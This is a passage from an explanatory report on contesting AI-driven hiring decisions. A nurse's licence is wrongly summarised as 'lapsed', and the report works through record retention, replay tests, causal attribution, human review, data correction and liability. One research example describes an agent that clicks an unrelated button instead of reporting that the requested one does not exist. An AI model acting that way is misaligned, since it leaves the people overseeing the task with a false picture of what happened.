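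Vendor A would have to keep its records for at least this long:

minimum retention = N + C + F

N is the longest time between when the record is created and when the notice arrives. C is the time the person has to ask for records. F is the time it takes for the employer to forward the request and the vendor to stop the deletion.

For this nurse, N is 30 days and C is 15. If F is 10 days, Vendor A would have to keep the recording for 55 days. But a retention period must also protect people who take longer to respond. US lending rules give refused borrowers 60 days to ask for reasons, and with the same allowance for job applicants the minimum would be:

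30 + 60 + 10 = 100 days

This assumes that the vendor suspends deletion as soon as it learns of a challenge. Otherwise the period must also cover the employer's answer, the review and any lawsuit. Adding just the 45 days that Colorado allows for answering a request for personal data would bring the total to 145 days.

The AI Act's six months would be long enough in this example, but might not be if the employer reused the summary for another vacancy 180 days later and sent a notice 30 days after that. N would then be 210 days, and the minimum would rise to 280 days. Vendor A cannot predict this when its tool writes the summary, so it would be better for Vendor A to keep the recording until 70 days after the employer sends the notice.

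Longer storage conflicts with data minimisation, so Jenkins and colleagues suggest retention rules that separate routine data from evidence. Vendor A could delete its working files after 30 days and keep only the recording, the final summary and the technical details of the run.

### Contract terms on records

An employer could write the following terms into its contract with Vendor A, and similar ones into its contract with Vendor B.

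- The vendor records the employer's trace identifier and returns it with every output.
- It keeps the input, the output, the model version and the instructions until 70 days after the employer notifies the applicant. The employer tells the vendor the date of the notice.
- The employer forwards a challenge within five days, and the vendor suspends deletion within another five. The suspension lasts until the employer confirms that the dispute is over.
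- The vendor supplies all records about the applicant within 15 days. It may remove trade secrets but not the text about the applicant.
- It sends the latest hash of its log to an independent timestamping service every day.
- It transfers any records that are still within the retention period before the contract ends, and requires the same of its own suppliers.

The last term matters if Vendor A goes out of business or if another company runs the model behind its tool. A small clinic may struggle to get a large vendor to accept such a list. The EU's AI Office may publish free model terms for contracts under Article 25. These would be voluntary and meant for providers of high-risk systems, but a clinic could use them as a starting point.

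The nurse is not a party to these contracts and usually could not enforce them, so their value depends on the employer's willingness to use them. More simply, the employer could save its own copies of the recording and the summary when Vendor A delivers them. Vendor A could then delete its files after 30 days without destroying the evidence. If the signed receipt included hashes of both, a reviewer could also check that the employer had not changed its copies.

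## Working out which system caused the outcome

Suppose the employer has kept every record, and a reviewer has found that the nurse said "renewed" and Vendor A's tool wrote "lapsed". This proves that the tool made a mistake but not that the mistake changed the outcome. The employer could reply that Vendor B's model would have given a failing score anyway. To answer that, someone has to find out what score the model would have given with a correct summary.

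### Explanations of a single model

The usual methods for explaining a decision deal with one model at a time. A counterfactual explanation, for example, describes a change to the input that would have changed the result. "A valid licence would have changed the result" is a true counterfactual explanation of Vendor B's score, and it would alert the nurse, who has a valid licence, to the error. But it describes only how Vendor B's model responds to its input, so it does not show whether the nurse, Vendor A's tool or somebody else introduced the error.

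The nurse might also receive a different explanation, because several can be true at once. Huang and Grote imagine a bank that refuses a woman a mortgage because its records overstate her debt-to-income ratio. An explanation that included this ratio would reveal the error. But clerical errors are largely random, so no rule for choosing explanations can ensure that she gets the one she needs. Huang and Grote recommend that the bank show her its record, correct any mistakes and run the application again.

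Feature attribution divides a score among the facts that produced it. The best-known method, SHAP, uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. In principle, the software adds the facts one at a time in every possible order, notes how much each one changes the score, and takes the average. The results add up to the difference between this applicant's score and a baseline, such as the average score. If the average were 74, the nurse's score might break down like this:

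74 − 21 (licence) + 8 (experience) − 3 (qualifications) = 58

If the software treated each sentence of the summary as a separate fact, it would direct a reviewer to the words "lapsed in 2021". That would help, but the calculation would be the same if the licence really had lapsed. The 21 points compare the nurse with an average applicant rather than with the nurse's true record, so they do not measure the effect of the error.

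Shapley values can look more exact than they are. RC Trust's *Making shapley values useful for scientific inference* points out that they do not, on their own, show how certain an explanation is. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that someone who challenges a SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation of the model, not the model itself.

### What explanations can prove

Freiesleben and colleagues, a German research team, have shown mathematically how little counterfactual explanations and two other common explanation methods, LIME and Anchors, can prove. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour in cases close to one applicant's. Anchors searches for a few facts that almost always lead to the same decision in similar cases.

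People usually find errors with these methods by comparing an explanation with common sense. For example, LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan improves an applicant's chances, which seems backwards. Freiesleben and colleagues assumed that common sense was right in such conflicts, and even then they proved only that the model made a mistake somewhere among similar cases. For each method, they gave a counterexample in which the decision about the applicant was still correct. Most models make mistakes somewhere, so proving that one did gives an employer little reason to reverse a particular decision.

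The proofs do not cover SHAP. Freiesleben and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold for other explanation methods, but they have not proved this.

Freiesleben and colleagues did prove that wrong facts can be enough to challenge a decision, if the person can show the true facts and those facts would change the decision. The proof assumes that the model handles correct facts properly, which an employer that relies on the model can hardly deny. They therefore recommend that people be able to test the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

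Disagreement between equally good models can also be evidence. If a lender could have trained ten equally accurate models and three would have approved the loan, the estimated chance that such a model gets this applicant wrong is at least 30%. But this assumes that the facts about the applicant are correct. If all ten models received the same incorrect "lapsed" entry, they might all reject the nurse.

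### Replaying the decision

Replay tests whether a wrong fact changed the result. A tester runs part of the chain again from stored records, changes one element and compares the outcomes. In the nurse's case, the tester would:

1. Freeze the inputs by retrieving the exact summary, instructions, model version and settings behind the original score, as well as the cut-off of 70.
2. Copy the summary and change only "lapsed" to "renewed".
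3. Run Vendor B's model 50 times on each version, with no memory of earlier runs.
4. Count how many scores in each group fall below 70.
5. Compare the two counts.

The tester should change only the one word rather than ask Vendor A's tool for a new summary, because a new summary would probably differ in other wording too, and that could affect the score. The tester should also alternate between the two versions, in case Vendor B updates its model during the test. The number of runs should be fixed in advance so that nobody can stop when the results suit them.

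The test needs many runs because the model's scores vary. For example, the scores might average 58 with the error and 81 without it, but individual scores might typically differ from those averages by about nine points.

| Summary | Runs | Rejections | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lapsed in 2021" | 50 | 46 | 0.92 |
| "Renewed in 2021" | 50 | 6 | 0.12 |

If these shares are right, running each version only once would miss the pattern of a rejection with the error and a pass without it about 19% of the time.

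The 46 rejections also show that the replay reproduces the original result. If the unchanged summary had usually passed, the tester would have to look for what else was different on the day of the decision.

The error raised the share of runs ending in rejection from 0.12 to 0.92, a difference of 0.80. The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance variation in the runs, is about 0.68 to 0.92. The difference has the same form as the measure of contribution that Hu and colleagues proposed. It is close to 1 only if nearly all runs with the error end in rejection and nearly all runs without it end in a pass.

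### How likely it is that the error was necessary

The nurse has a slightly different question. The employer has already rejected the nurse after an error, so how likely is it that the nurse would have passed without it? The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this the probability of necessity. Under two assumptions, the formula is:

probability of necessity = (0.92 − 0.12) / 0.92 ≈ 0.87

In 100 runs with each summary, 92 would end in rejection with the error and 12 without it. If those 12 would have ended in rejection either way, the other 80 of the 92 rejections happened only because of the error, and 80/92 is about 0.87. Allowing for chance variation in the 50 runs, the range is roughly 0.72 to 0.94.

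One assumption is exogeneity, which means that whether a run uses the wrong or the correct sentence is unrelated to anything else that affects the result. A careful replay meets this condition because the tester chooses the sentence and keeps everything else the same.

The other assumption is monotonicity, that the error never helps the applicant, so there is no run in which the nurse would pass with "lapsed" but fail with "renewed". This seems reasonable for a licence, but random variation could produce an occasional exception. Without monotonicity, the same results would still put the probability between 0.87 and 0.96, before allowing for chance, so 0.87 is the cautious figure.

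The figure covers only one sentence and doesn't measure how much blame Vendor A deserves. Another replay might show that Vendor B's model would have passed the nurse if the employer had given it the full transcript. In that case, both the wrong word and the employer's choice of input could have been necessary for the rejection.

### When a file contains two errors

Correcting one error may make little difference if another would have led to the same result. Suppose Vendor B's model also reads a summary of the nurse's references, in which Vendor C's tool has wrongly written that a previous employer dismissed the nurse. The tester runs each combination of corrected and uncorrected errors 50 times.

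| Licence | Reference | Rejections out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 49 |
| Correct | Wrong | 46 |
| Wrong | Correct | 46 |
| Correct | Correct | 6 |

Correcting only the licence reduces the rejections from 49 to 46, and so does correcting only the reference, but correcting both reduces them to 6. Either mistake was enough to get the application rejected, so Vendor A and Vendor C could each argue that their own mistake hardly mattered. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined.

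The formula that Hu and colleagues propose works badly in this case. If each error alone made rejection certain, removing one would not change the outcome, so each vendor's contribution would be zero. All the responsibility would then fall on what they call the institutional layer, which could have prevented the harm through standards or monitoring. This is a strange result, because each vendor made an error serious enough to lose someone a job.

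A tester could instead check whether each error would have changed the outcome in an otherwise correct file. In the table, either error alone raises rejections from 6 to 46, so this test reveals both vendors' mistakes.

But this test fails when errors matter only together. Suppose a nurse's correct score is 81, each error takes off 8 points, and scores don't vary between runs. The nurse passes with one error, scoring 73, but fails with both, scoring 65. Each error looks harmless in an otherwise correct file, although correcting either one in the actual file would have prevented the rejection. If we measure contributions by correcting one error at a time, each error contributes 1, making a total of 2 for a single rejection, so these figures cannot be shares of the blame.

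Shapley values would avoid that problem by dividing the effect between the vendors. But they would divide it equally whether either error was enough to cause the outcome or both were needed, and that difference may matter in deciding who should pay.

The safest approach is to test every combination and report all the results. Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion about discrimination. In their example, a rejected applicant would not have got an interview if only their race had been changed to white or only their gender to male, but would have got one if both had been changed. Someone who tested race and gender separately would miss this. But testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten suspected errors have 1,024 combinations, which would require 51,200 runs at 50 runs each, so a tester would have to start with the errors most likely to matter.

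### Retired models and uncooperative vendors

By the time the nurse challenges the decision, Vendor B may have replaced its model, or another company may have withdrawn the base model it was built on. A replay on the new model shows only how that model behaves. If the new model usually rejects the summary with "lapsed" and passes the one with "renewed", that supports the nurse's case, especially if the update was small. If it passes both, the old model might still have rejected the nurse because of the licence.

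The employer could also compare past decisions about applicants whose summaries mentioned a lapsed licence with decisions about those whose licences were valid. This is much weaker than replay. People with lapsed licences may have been out of work for longer, which could itself lower their scores, so the comparison would not meet the exogeneity condition. It would be better for the vendor to keep each version available for testing until the deadline for challenges has passed.

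If Vendor B still has the model but refuses to rerun it, the employer may be able to do the test itself. As a customer, it could submit the two summaries as new applications. Vendor B's terms might forbid this, or its product might not let the employer choose the model version. The nurse has no such access and would need help from the employer, a regulator or a court.

Vendors have a legitimate reason to limit testing. Huang and Grote acknowledge that someone who can query a model many times may be able to copy it or infer private information. But 100 runs on two almost identical summaries would reveal very little, and an independent examiner could do them confidentially. Whether a court could hold a refusal against Vendor B depends on who has the burden of proof.

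### Finding the faulty step automatically

In a chain as short as the nurse's, a person can check every hand-over. Teams of AI agents may take more than 100 steps on one task, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the cause of a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark for testing such methods. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems that tried to answer research questions, often using the web. Three experts spent about 84 hours identifying the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

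Experts looked for the decisive error in each failure, meaning a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there were several, they chose the earliest. Language models were then used to identify the same agent and step from the logs. At best, they identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time.

Results have improved a lot since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes software that works backward from the failure through the information each step used. The software marks where an error entered, spread or was corrected, and picks up to four possible causes. A language model then judges, without rerunning anything, whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure.

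*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models do about as well when simply asked to find the fault. The table shows some of the best published results from 2025 and 2026. In the rows for newer models, the two figures come from different models.

| Method | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
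| Asking a model, 2025 | Who&When, both parts | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Tracing errors backward, 2026 | Who&When, automatically designed systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Tracing errors backward, 2026 | Who&When, a system designed by hand | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Asking newer models, 2026 | Who&When, automatically designed systems | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Asking newer models, 2026 | Who&When, a system designed by hand | 82.1% | 39.3% |

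The two methods are not strictly comparable. Zheng and colleagues report percentages consistent with test sets of only 63 and 28 failures, about half the size of the sets Liao and colleagues used.

Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' internal activity could be a better guide to which step caused a failure than the models' answers. In the automatically designed systems, a simple detector that used one Qwen model's internal activity, and was trained on other failures, found the right step 47.6% of the time. The model's own answers were right at most 14.3% of the time.

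Better records also help. The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not everything it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 220 failures with complete records. The paper's main method found the right step in 30.3% of cases with the full records, but in only about 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. Rerunning the systems to test suspected steps raised the figure from 30.3% to 33.3%. Someone investigating the nurse's case without the recording would face the same difficulty.

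### Disagreement about the right answer

These accuracy figures measure how often software agrees with human experts, who may disagree or be unsure. Who&When's experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers before discussing them. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 29 of the failures and found the official answer uncertain in 14. GPT-5 agreed with the official step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

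One reason is that quite different changes can each rescue the same failed task, as Ma and colleagues found. In one case, a coordinating agent told another agent to click a button that did not exist, and that agent clicked something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. Blaming either agent alone would be misleading, so *ASCon* (2026) allows several agents to be at fault for the same failure.

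The answer can also depend on the rule for assigning blame. Suppose the employer had used another AI system to compare each summary with the recording, and that system missed the word "lapsed". Under the Who&When rule, Vendor A's tool would be at fault because it made the earliest decisive error. Chen and colleagues instead blame a checker that misses an error it was supposed to catch, because until then the system could still have recovered. Under their rule, the employer's checking system would be at fault. Engineers can choose whichever rule helps them repair a system, but a court has to apply the law.

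Ma and colleagues avoid some of these problems by testing suspicions directly. Their software restores the system to the suspected step, changes the instruction or plan there, and runs the system again. This confirmed or ruled out 30% to 60% of the suspicions and left the rest unresolved. The method also requires the system to save enough information to restart mid-task.

### Using the results against a company

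Software with an accuracy of 74% is probably not reliable enough to support an accusation. If each agent belonged to a different company, it would name the wrong company in about 260 of every 1,000 disputes.

The risk is greater for a company that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose three companies are involved in 1,000 disputes, and Vendor A is at fault in 100 of them. Software that is right 74% of the time would correctly name Vendor A in 74 of those. In the other 900 disputes, it would make 234 mistakes. If it spread them evenly between the two innocent companies in each case, it would wrongly name Vendor A 117 times. It would therefore accuse Vendor A 191 times in total, and only 39% of those accusations would be correct. Such an accusation alone would not show that Vendor A was more likely than not to be at fault.

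The real figure could be better or worse. A chain of three systems may be easier to analyse than a log with 100 steps. But the benchmarks consist mainly of research questions, web tasks and software repairs. They also contain only known failures, whereas in a hiring dispute someone first has to establish that the rejection was a mistake.

Automatic attribution is therefore more useful for deciding where to look than for proving who was at fault. If the software identifies Vendor A as the cause, a reviewer can compare the summary with the recording, then rerun Vendor B's scoring with the correct sentence. Vendor A could check the recording too and ask an independent examiner to repeat the rerun, but it would have much more trouble contesting a language model's opinion about a log.

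## Getting the decision reviewed and the error corrected

A replay can show that the nurse was rejected because of one wrong word, but the employer still has to act on that finding. The nurse needs the employer to reconsider the rejection and correct the record, and it might do only one of these. The employer could invite the nurse to another interview but leave "lapsed" in the file, or correct the file but let the rejection stand.

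### What makes a human review real

Colorado's Act gives a rejected applicant an opportunity for "meaningful human review". The legislature defined this as review by someone with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must be trained, must consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and must not default to the system's output. They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

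The table applies the four central conditions to the nurse.

| Condition | A review that repeats the error | A review that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A support worker reads back the score | A hiring manager can reopen the application |
| Training | The reviewer can interpret Vendor B's scores | The reviewer also knows that the scores depend on machine-written summaries |
| Primary evidence | The reviewer rereads Vendor A's summary | The reviewer plays the recording and looks up the licence |
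| No defaulting | The reviewer looks for reasons to confirm the 58 | The reviewer decides what the evidence shows before looking at the score |

In a chain, the condition on evidence matters most. A manager with full authority who rereads the summary will see "lapsed in 2021" and may confirm the rejection in good faith. The Act does not define primary evidence, so an employer could argue that the summary qualifies because Vendor B's model scored it. That would be a poor reading, since the summary is another AI system's account of the evidence. However, the condition covers only "available" evidence, so if Vendor A has deleted the recording, the reviewer can only check the licence itself.

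The Chamber of Commerce reads the test more loosely. Crenshaw argues that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, and that the October draft demanded too much. This reading leaves out the Act's conditions on evidence and defaulting, the two that would help the nurse.

The Colorado Department of Law's August draft would add that, whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Senior managers could not steer the result. No person made the decision to reject the nurse, so the closest equivalent would be to exclude whoever chose the cut-off or connected the two tools.

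One example in the draft could cause a reviewer to miss the nurse's error. In this example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer confirms that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was too low, and the draft treats the review as complete. A reviewer who followed this example would test Vendor B's model, find that it worked properly, and stop.

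Elsewhere, the draft tells reviewers to choose a type of review that could change the outcome, and it mentions errors of accuracy and transcription. The reviewer is more likely to choose the right type if the nurse states in the request that the licence is valid and attaches a copy.

The right to review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules spell out when a company may decline. Under the August draft, the company would have to prove that a review was unreasonable, using specific evidence on factors such as cost, the harm to the person and the value of checking the primary evidence. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable when someone faces a severe and irreversible loss of a basic human need, such as housing. A lost job offer may not qualify, but playing a 24-minute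 recording costs little, so the employer would struggle to justify a refusal.

Staney reports that under the adopted rules an employer must acknowledge a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45. He also notes that a court order has put enforcement of the Act on hold until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. For now, a nurse whose employer ignored the request could not count on the attorney general to enforce the Act.

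### How far reviewers defer to AI

Even a reviewer who has the primary evidence may not use it well. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
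|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the image in front of them, which is equivalent to having the nurse's recording. Experience helped, but wrong suggestions still cut the most experienced group's accuracy by almost half.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found similar deference in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, 528 people chose candidates with or without advice from a simulated AI system. Without advice, or with unbiased advice, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system strongly favoured one group, they favoured that group too, in up to about 90% of cases.

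Neither experiment tested a formal appeal. A reviewer who knows that someone disputes the result may be more careful, so these figures could overstate the problem. Still, they are a good reason for the nurse's reviewer to listen to the interview first and write down what the nurse said about the licence before opening the summary and the score.

Staney warns that recruiters have little time for this, since employers bought these tools to process applications faster. The adopted rules also say AI "may not assist" in the review. This prevents an employer from handing the appeal to another model, which might share the first one's faults. It may also stop the reviewer from using software to search a long recording. A link from the summary's claim to six seconds of audio should be acceptable because the original process created it, but a strict reading might forbid it.

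### Disputes under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

The Fair Credit Reporting Act contains one of the most detailed procedures for correcting errors. The nurse could use it only if a court treated a company like Vendor B as a consumer reporting agency, which is the question at issue in the Eightfold case. The procedure would then work as follows.

1. The nurse disputes the entry with Vendor B, free of charge.
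2. Within five business days, Vendor B notifies whoever supplied the entry and passes on the relevant information from the nurse.
3. The supplier investigates, reviews that information and reports back.
4. Vendor B completes its own reinvestigation within 30 days of the dispute, or up to 45 if the nurse sends more information during that time. It must correct or delete anything that is inaccurate or that it cannot verify.
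5. Within five business days of finishing, Vendor B sends the nurse the results.

If the dispute remains unresolved, the nurse can add a short statement to the file. If Vendor B deletes the entry, the nurse can ask it to notify anyone who received the report for employment purposes in the previous two years. Vendor B does not send these notices automatically, so the nurse has to know which recipients to name.

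In the nurse's chain, the supplier might be the employer, which passed the summary to Vendor B, or Vendor A, if its tool sent the text directly. Either could confirm only that the summary contains the word "lapsed". A federal appeals court rejected that kind of check in *Johnson v. MBNA America Bank* (2004). The bank had compared a disputed debt with its own computer records without consulting underlying documents such as the account application. The court held that the Act requires a reasonable investigation and upheld a jury's verdict against the bank. By the same reasoning, a supplier that still had the recording should check the summary against it.

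If the recording no longer exists, Vendor B may be unable to verify the entry and would have to delete it. Deletion alone might not save the nurse's application, because a model that finds no licence in a nurse's summary could also give a low score, so the nurse needs the file to contain "renewed in 2021".

### Rectification in the European Union

Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected without undue delay. The controller must normally respond within one month, but can take two more for complex or numerous requests. Under Article 18, the nurse can also ask the employer to restrict its use of the disputed entry while it checks the facts. That could stop the employer from reusing the summary for another vacancy.

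Article 16 also covers incomplete data and lets people supply an additional statement. This helps when everything in a summary is true but something important is missing, such as why the nurse left a previous job after three months.

Under Article 19, the controller must tell each recipient of the data about a correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the nurse asks, the controller must also identify the recipients. A processor can be a recipient, so the employer would have to tell Vendor B about the correction even if Vendor B is only a processor. The nurse does not have to know that Vendor B exists, which is an advantage over the American procedure.

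However, Article 19 requires the employer only to pass on the correction. It does not expressly require Vendor B to calculate a new score or the employer to reconsider the rejection. For that, the nurse would rely on the separate right under Article 22 to contest an automated decision.

### Whether a summary is a fact or an evaluation

Colorado also lets people correct "factually incorrect or materially inaccurate" personal data used in a decision. Colorado's general privacy law excludes job applicants, but the Act expressly extends this right to them. The Act does not require employers to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". An employer might argue that an AI-written summary of an interview is an evaluation and so does not have to be corrected.

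The better approach is to classify each statement separately. A statement is a fact if evidence from outside the system could prove it wrong.

| Statement | Likely treatment | What the nurse can do |
|---|---|---|
| "Nursing licence lapsed in 2021" | Fact | Correct it with a copy of the licence |
| "Left last post after three months" | Fact, possibly misleading | Ask to add the reason |
| "Unstable employment" | Mixed | Correct the dates behind it, and contest the label through human review |
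| "Weak communicator" | Opinion | Contest it through human review |
| "58 out of 100" | Score | Ask for a new calculation from corrected data |

A sentence's classification should not depend on which system wrote it. Otherwise, an employer could prevent any fact from being corrected by having a model rewrite it as part of an assessment.

Thornhill's comment in Contestability gives an example with the same structure. An employer requires twelve months of relevant experience and records an applicant as having four. The applicant might dispute the record, the way the employer applied its criterion, or the inference it drew. A right to correct data covers only the first. Thornhill therefore wants the rules to distinguish correcting data from questioning an organisation's reliance on a score.

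The EU's Court of Justice took a related approach in *Nowak* (2017), holding that an examiner's comments on an exam script are personal data and that their accuracy depends on the purpose for which they were collected. A candidate cannot use the right to rectification to improve wrong answers, but can object if the examiner's comments belong to someone else's script. Vendor A's summary was meant to record what the nurse had said, so a summary that says the opposite is inaccurate for that purpose.

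The purpose would also matter if the nurse had mistakenly said "lapsed" in the interview. The summary would then record the interview accurately but give the wrong licence status. Since the employer used the summary to judge whether the nurse could work, the nurse should still be able to add the correct status.

California offers less help with this problem. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the state's privacy law includes a general right to correct data, but that its rules on automated decisions do not mention correction.

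Proving an error may be easier in Colorado than it first appears. Under the August draft, a person's assertion is enough if the employer did not receive the data directly from that person and has no documents to support the data. The employer could reply that everything came from the nurse's interview. But the nurse never said "lapsed", and without the recording the employer may have nothing to support that word.

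### Why correcting the source is not enough

Changing "lapsed" to "renewed" in Vendor A's summary does not change the score that Vendor B's model has already produced from it. The error may also remain in several other places.

| What still contains the error | What the employer should do |
|---|---|
| Vendor B's stored copy of the summary | Replace it and have Vendor B confirm the change |
| The score of 58 | Mark it as invalid and calculate a new one |
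| The rejection | Withdraw it until the review is over |
| A copied phrase in a recruiter's form | Search for the nurse's application number and for "lapsed" |
| The hiring agent's stored memory | Find and replace any note about the licence |
| A second application that reused the summary | Score it again and review the outcome |

Records of which outputs depended on the summary would identify the score and the rejection, but they may miss the agent's memory. Suppose that after sending the rejection, the agent saved the note "applicant 4471 not currently licensed". A search for "lapsed" would miss this note, which may also have no link to the summary. If the agent consults the note when the nurse reapplies, it could reject the nurse again even though every official record is correct.

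The employer should search the agent's memory for the nurse's name and number, then test whether the agent still treats the nurse as unlicensed. If agents share notes, as OpenAI's did during its July 2026 tests, the employer has to search those notes too.

A corrected error can also come back. Vendor A's tool may repeat the mistake if it summarises the recording again during an update, or a backup may restore the old text. The Fair Credit Reporting Act addresses a similar problem by forbidding credit reporting agencies to restore a deleted entry unless its supplier certifies that the entry is complete and accurate. The agency must tell the consumer within five business days after restoring an entry. An employer could adopt a similar rule by locking the corrected sentence and requiring a person to approve any later change.

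Colorado's August draft partly addresses the problem. It would require an employer to correct the data in its "existing systems" and, if the applicant asks for reconsideration, to repeat the decision-making process with the correct data and send the applicant the result. For data held elsewhere, the October draft would have required the employer to name the companies that have it, but the applicant would have had to contact each one.

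A single rerun may not be enough either. In the invented replay, Vendor B's model rejected even the corrected summary in 12% of runs, so after one rerun the employer might wrongly conclude that the licence had made no difference. The employer should average several runs or let the human reviewer decide without the score.

### The steps in the nurse's case

Suppose that the employer still has the recording and that Colorado's rules apply in full. The nurse asks for help on 17 April 2027.

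1. The nurse requests the personal data, a correction and a human review on the same day, and attaches a copy of the licence.
2. The employer suspends the rejection if the post is still open, and tells both vendors to stop deleting records.
3. It acknowledges the request by 27 April.
4. The reviewer plays the recording, checks the licence and writes down what they show.
5. The reviewer compares this with the summary and finds the word "lapsed".
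6. The employer corrects the summary and locks the new wording.
7. It finds every copy, score, note and decision that used the old wording, and corrects or withdraws each one.
8. Vendor B's model scores the corrected summary several times, or the reviewer assesses the application without a score.
9. By 1 June, the employer sends the nurse the new decision, with the reasons for it and a list of the records it corrected.
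10. The employer checks other applicants' summaries for the same mistake.

Requesting a review without waiting for the data saves the nurse a lot of time. The employer has 45 days to supply the data and another 45 to complete a review. If the nurse made the requests one after the other, the process could take 90 days, and somebody else would probably have the job by then.

When the employer corrects the summary, it should keep the original wording as evidence of what happened, mark that version as wrong, and block other systems from using it.

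The August draft would require the employer to tell the nurse what type of review it carried out, which factors the reviewer considered, and why the decision did or did not change. General remarks about how the system works would not be enough. The employer would also have to record which primary evidence the reviewer had and when the review took place. These records would help an investigator tell whether the reviewer spent half an hour on the recording or approved the result in thirty seconds.

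None of this can restore a post that the employer has already filled. The draft requires employers to suspend an adverse outcome only "where possible", and it may not be possible to keep a hospital ward short of staff for 45 days. A fair substitute would be for the employer to consider the nurse for the next vacancy without a new application.

### How often people appeal

US health insurers have to report figures on appeals against their denials, but there seem to be no comparable national figures for automated hiring decisions. KFF, a health-policy research organisation, analysed the insurers' 2023 figures in two reports published in 2025. The figures cover all denials, whether or not AI played a part.

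| Type of insurance | Denials that people appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Plans sold on HealthCare.gov, claims for care within the insurer's network | Fewer than 1% | 44% |
| Medicare Advantage, requests for approval before treatment | 11.7% | 81.7%, at least in part |

Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans in the federal programme for older and disabled Americans, turned down about 3.2 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed about 374,000 of these denials and at least partly won about 306,000 of those appeals.

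If the other 2.8 million denials had been wrong as often, about 2.3 million people would have lost out by not appealing. The real number is probably lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Some appeals also succeed because the doctor supplies missing paperwork, not because the insurer made a mistake. But with a success rate above 80%, it is hard to believe that nearly all the unchallenged denials were right.

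Rejected job applicants will probably appeal less often than patients. A patient usually knows what treatment the doctor recommended and may have the doctor's help, whereas an applicant can easily believe that someone else was better. Applying for another job is also simpler than disputing a rejection.

Researchers at University College Dublin found that explanations reduced people's intention to appeal against unfavourable AI-assisted rulings. This can save people from pointless disputes when the ruling is right, but it is harmful when the explanation makes a wrong ruling seem reasonable. If told "Your licence history lowered your score", the nurse might check the record, or might accept a mistaken score without checking. An employer therefore should not treat a fall in appeals as evidence that its decisions have improved.

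### Individual appeals and system-wide audits

Critics argue that appeals place the burden on the people least able to carry it. A challenge takes time, confidence, documents and often good English, and someone who has just lost a job or a benefit may have none of these. An organisation can also settle appeals one by one without fixing the system that caused them.

Such a fault can affect thousands of people, as it did in Michigan's unemployment system. Between 2013 and 2015, the state's MiDAS software accused people of fraud without any human involvement. When the state later reviewed 22,427 of these cases, it found no fraud in 93% of them. The accused had a right to appeal, but this did not stop the system from making false accusations.

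Appeals cannot be the main way to find systematic errors, although an audit cannot replace them. Suppose Vendor A's tool gives the opposite of the applicant's licence status in 2% of 5,000 interview summaries, which affects 100 applicants. If 1% of them appealed, the employer would hear from one person. If the employer instead compared a random sample of 300 summaries with their recordings, it would find about six errors, with a better than 99% chance of finding at least one.

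The audit is much better at revealing the fault. But the nurse's summary would have only a 6% chance of being in the sample, so with the audit alone, the nurse would probably get neither a job nor a correction. Audits that compare average scores between groups can help individuals even less, because they miss arbitrary changes like those Nghiem and colleagues found in résumé summaries.

Appeals also bring in information that auditors lack. The nurse knows the licence is valid, but an auditor who looked only at summaries and scores would have no reason to doubt a summary that said it had lapsed. Once an appeal has exposed the error, the employer can search all 5,000 summaries for licences described as lapsed and check each one against the official register. It can then reopen the affected cases, including those of people who never complained.

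## Who is liable and what has to be proved

Correcting the file does not repay the nurse's lost wages. To recover them, the nurse needs a legal claim against at least one of the three companies and enough evidence to prove it.

Such a claim is hard to find. In the United States, an employer generally does not owe damages just for rejecting someone by mistake. Courts also rarely make a careless company pay for purely financial losses to someone it had no contract with, so the nurse would usually have to rely on a statute. Discrimination law might apply if, for example, Vendor A's tool made more speech-recognition errors for people with foreign accents than for other people. The Fair Credit Reporting Act might apply if the plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* win.

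### Three ways to divide liability

Suppose the nurse has a valid claim for $30,000. A court with complete evidence would assign 60% of the fault to Vendor A for the wrong word, 30% to the employer for relying on an unchecked summary, and 10% to Vendor B for selling a product with no way to check its input.

The law could make only the employer liable to the nurse and leave the employer to recover the vendors' shares from them. It could make each company liable only for its own share. Or it could make all three jointly liable, so that the nurse can collect the full sum from any of them and that company can then claim from the others. The table shows what the nurse would receive in each case.

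| Situation | Employer alone | Each according to fault | All jointly |
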